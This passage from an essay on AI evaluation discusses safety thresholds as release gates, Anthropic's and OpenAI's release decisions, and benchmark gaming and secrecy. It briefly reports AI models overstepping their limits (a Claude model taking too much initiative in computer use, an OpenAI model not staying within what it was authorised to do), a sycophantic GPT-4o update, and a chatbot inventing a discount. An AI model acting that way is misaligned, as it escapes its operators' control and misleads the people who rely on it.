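These thresholds work as gates, but crossing one doesn't necessarily stop a release. Because Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons, it adds software that detects and blocks such requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, with the more restricted version going to the general public.

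Anthropic also calculates a capability index from many tests, on which Opus 5.5 scored 169.12 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93. Yet it gave Sonnet narrower biology safeguards than Opus, because it judged Sonnet to be much less able to help develop new weapons. A rule based on the index would have needed a cut-off within that 1.19-point gap to treat the two models differently, and the cut-off would have had no particular connection with biology. This is fairly good evidence that separate results can change a decision, though it comes from the company's own account.

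Thresholds can also hide gradual changes. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, showed more of some kinds of misaligned behaviour than its predecessor, including taking too much initiative when using a computer. It said none of the increases "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". A series of models could each be slightly worse than the last without any of them crossing the threshold.

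Someone still has to make an overall judgement. Anthropic's risk report covering Opus 4.6 includes a "risk-benefit determination" and a chapter on the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz describes several stages of internal review, after which, he says, the chief executive decides whatever he wants. In the next day's post, he agreed with the release but argued that the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for later models. This is an outsider's opinion, but Anthropic does both set the thresholds and judge whether its models have crossed them. Outside testing by METR is a partial check, and Anthropic says METR agreed with its conclusion on AI research.

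A developer can also change what happens when a model fails. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out these thresholds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

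That condition lets competition offset risk, which a gate is supposed to prevent. One argument for it is that a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. But the original promise would have mattered most when Anthropic had the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic removed it without needing anyone else's consent. A gate in a law or a contract would be harder for one company to change.

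OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies sometimes hold a model back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped a public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Reuters was relaying another newspaper's report, so its article is better evidence that OpenAI held Astra back than of how it made the decision. Managers may have used a fixed threshold or weighed the results case by case.

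### Selective reporting and gaming

When results are reported separately, developers can more easily advertise only the good ones, as the variety of benchmarks in their announcements suggests. If two equally good models are run on ten tests, each will probably lead on several by chance, and each developer can advertise the tests where its model led. A composite score with fixed components prevents this, and so does a table with fixed columns. Dynaboard also prevents developers from using a different version for each test, because they submit the model itself and the platform runs it on every dataset.

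Gates give developers a reason to aim just above the minimum, and a model below the minimum can pass by luck. Suppose a gate requires a model to refuse 80% of harmful requests on a test with 500 of them. A model with a true refusal rate of 78% has about a 15% chance of passing. If the developer submits ten versions with that rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. Requiring 83% on the test would cut a single version's chance to less than 1%, but a model with a true refusal rate of 82%, which meets the 80% requirement, would then fail about 70% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts, or using new questions each time, avoids some of this trade-off.

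Another defence is secrecy. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, review economic models in which hiding or randomising part of a test reduces gaming. In one of these, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. Consider the AI team that has 10 units of effort for coding (x) and safety (y). If a coin toss after the work is finished decides which of them counts, the team's expected score is

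½√x + ½√y

and it does best with 5 units on each. Announcing equal weights would have the same effect here. Randomising can do better when developers know more than the evaluator about which objective is easier for them, and when they dislike risk.

Truong and colleagues warn that users can't tell what a secret test measures, and that a company selling services to developers might design its test to suit them. The questions may not stay secret, because anyone testing a commercial model over the internet has to send them to its developer. The researchers recommend keeping the questions, answers and scoring formula private, but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

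Hiding the threshold for a safety gate seems to do more harm than good, because the company could then change it after seeing the result. Anthropic published its threshold of 85%, so outsiders can compare it with Opus 5.5's 55.8%.

### Choosing one model

Most buyers end up with one model, or a few, however many results a leaderboard publishes. They may also simplify the results themselves, for example by counting how many columns each model wins, which would favour B. Their rough composite isn't necessarily better than an expert's careful one, but if they can see the separate results, they can at least notice a score of 65 that they would not accept.

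In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue that people who build products with language models should write down their own constraints and test for them. Their example is Air Canada, which a Canadian court held liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a bereavement discount that did not exist. The chatbot probably used a GPT model, and GPT-3.5 scored close to the best on general benchmarks at the time, but this mistake would have been hard to predict from those scores.

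The airline could have listed its policies and had a second language model play difficult customers, such as a stranded traveller or someone pushing for a discount. Software could then have checked each reply against the policies. This would be a gate for one particular job. Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing, though. To be 95% confident that a chatbot breaks the rules less than once in a thousand conversations, a company would need about 3,000 test conversations without a single failure, and they would have to resemble real ones.

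There is little evidence on whether reporting several objectives changes what buyers choose. Santhanam and colleagues calculated how rankings change with the weights, but did not observe anyone choosing a system. Ma and colleagues left users' preferences to future work, though they mention earlier research on how people trade accuracy against delay in speech translation. Most of the researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed wanted leaderboards to include costs, but people don't always use the information they ask for.

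No study seems to have compared the choices people make when they see a single score with the choices they make when they see separate results. Researchers could give two groups of buyers the same models and task, but show only one group the separate results. They would then need to track how well the chosen models work in use, because the group with more information might choose differently without choosing better.
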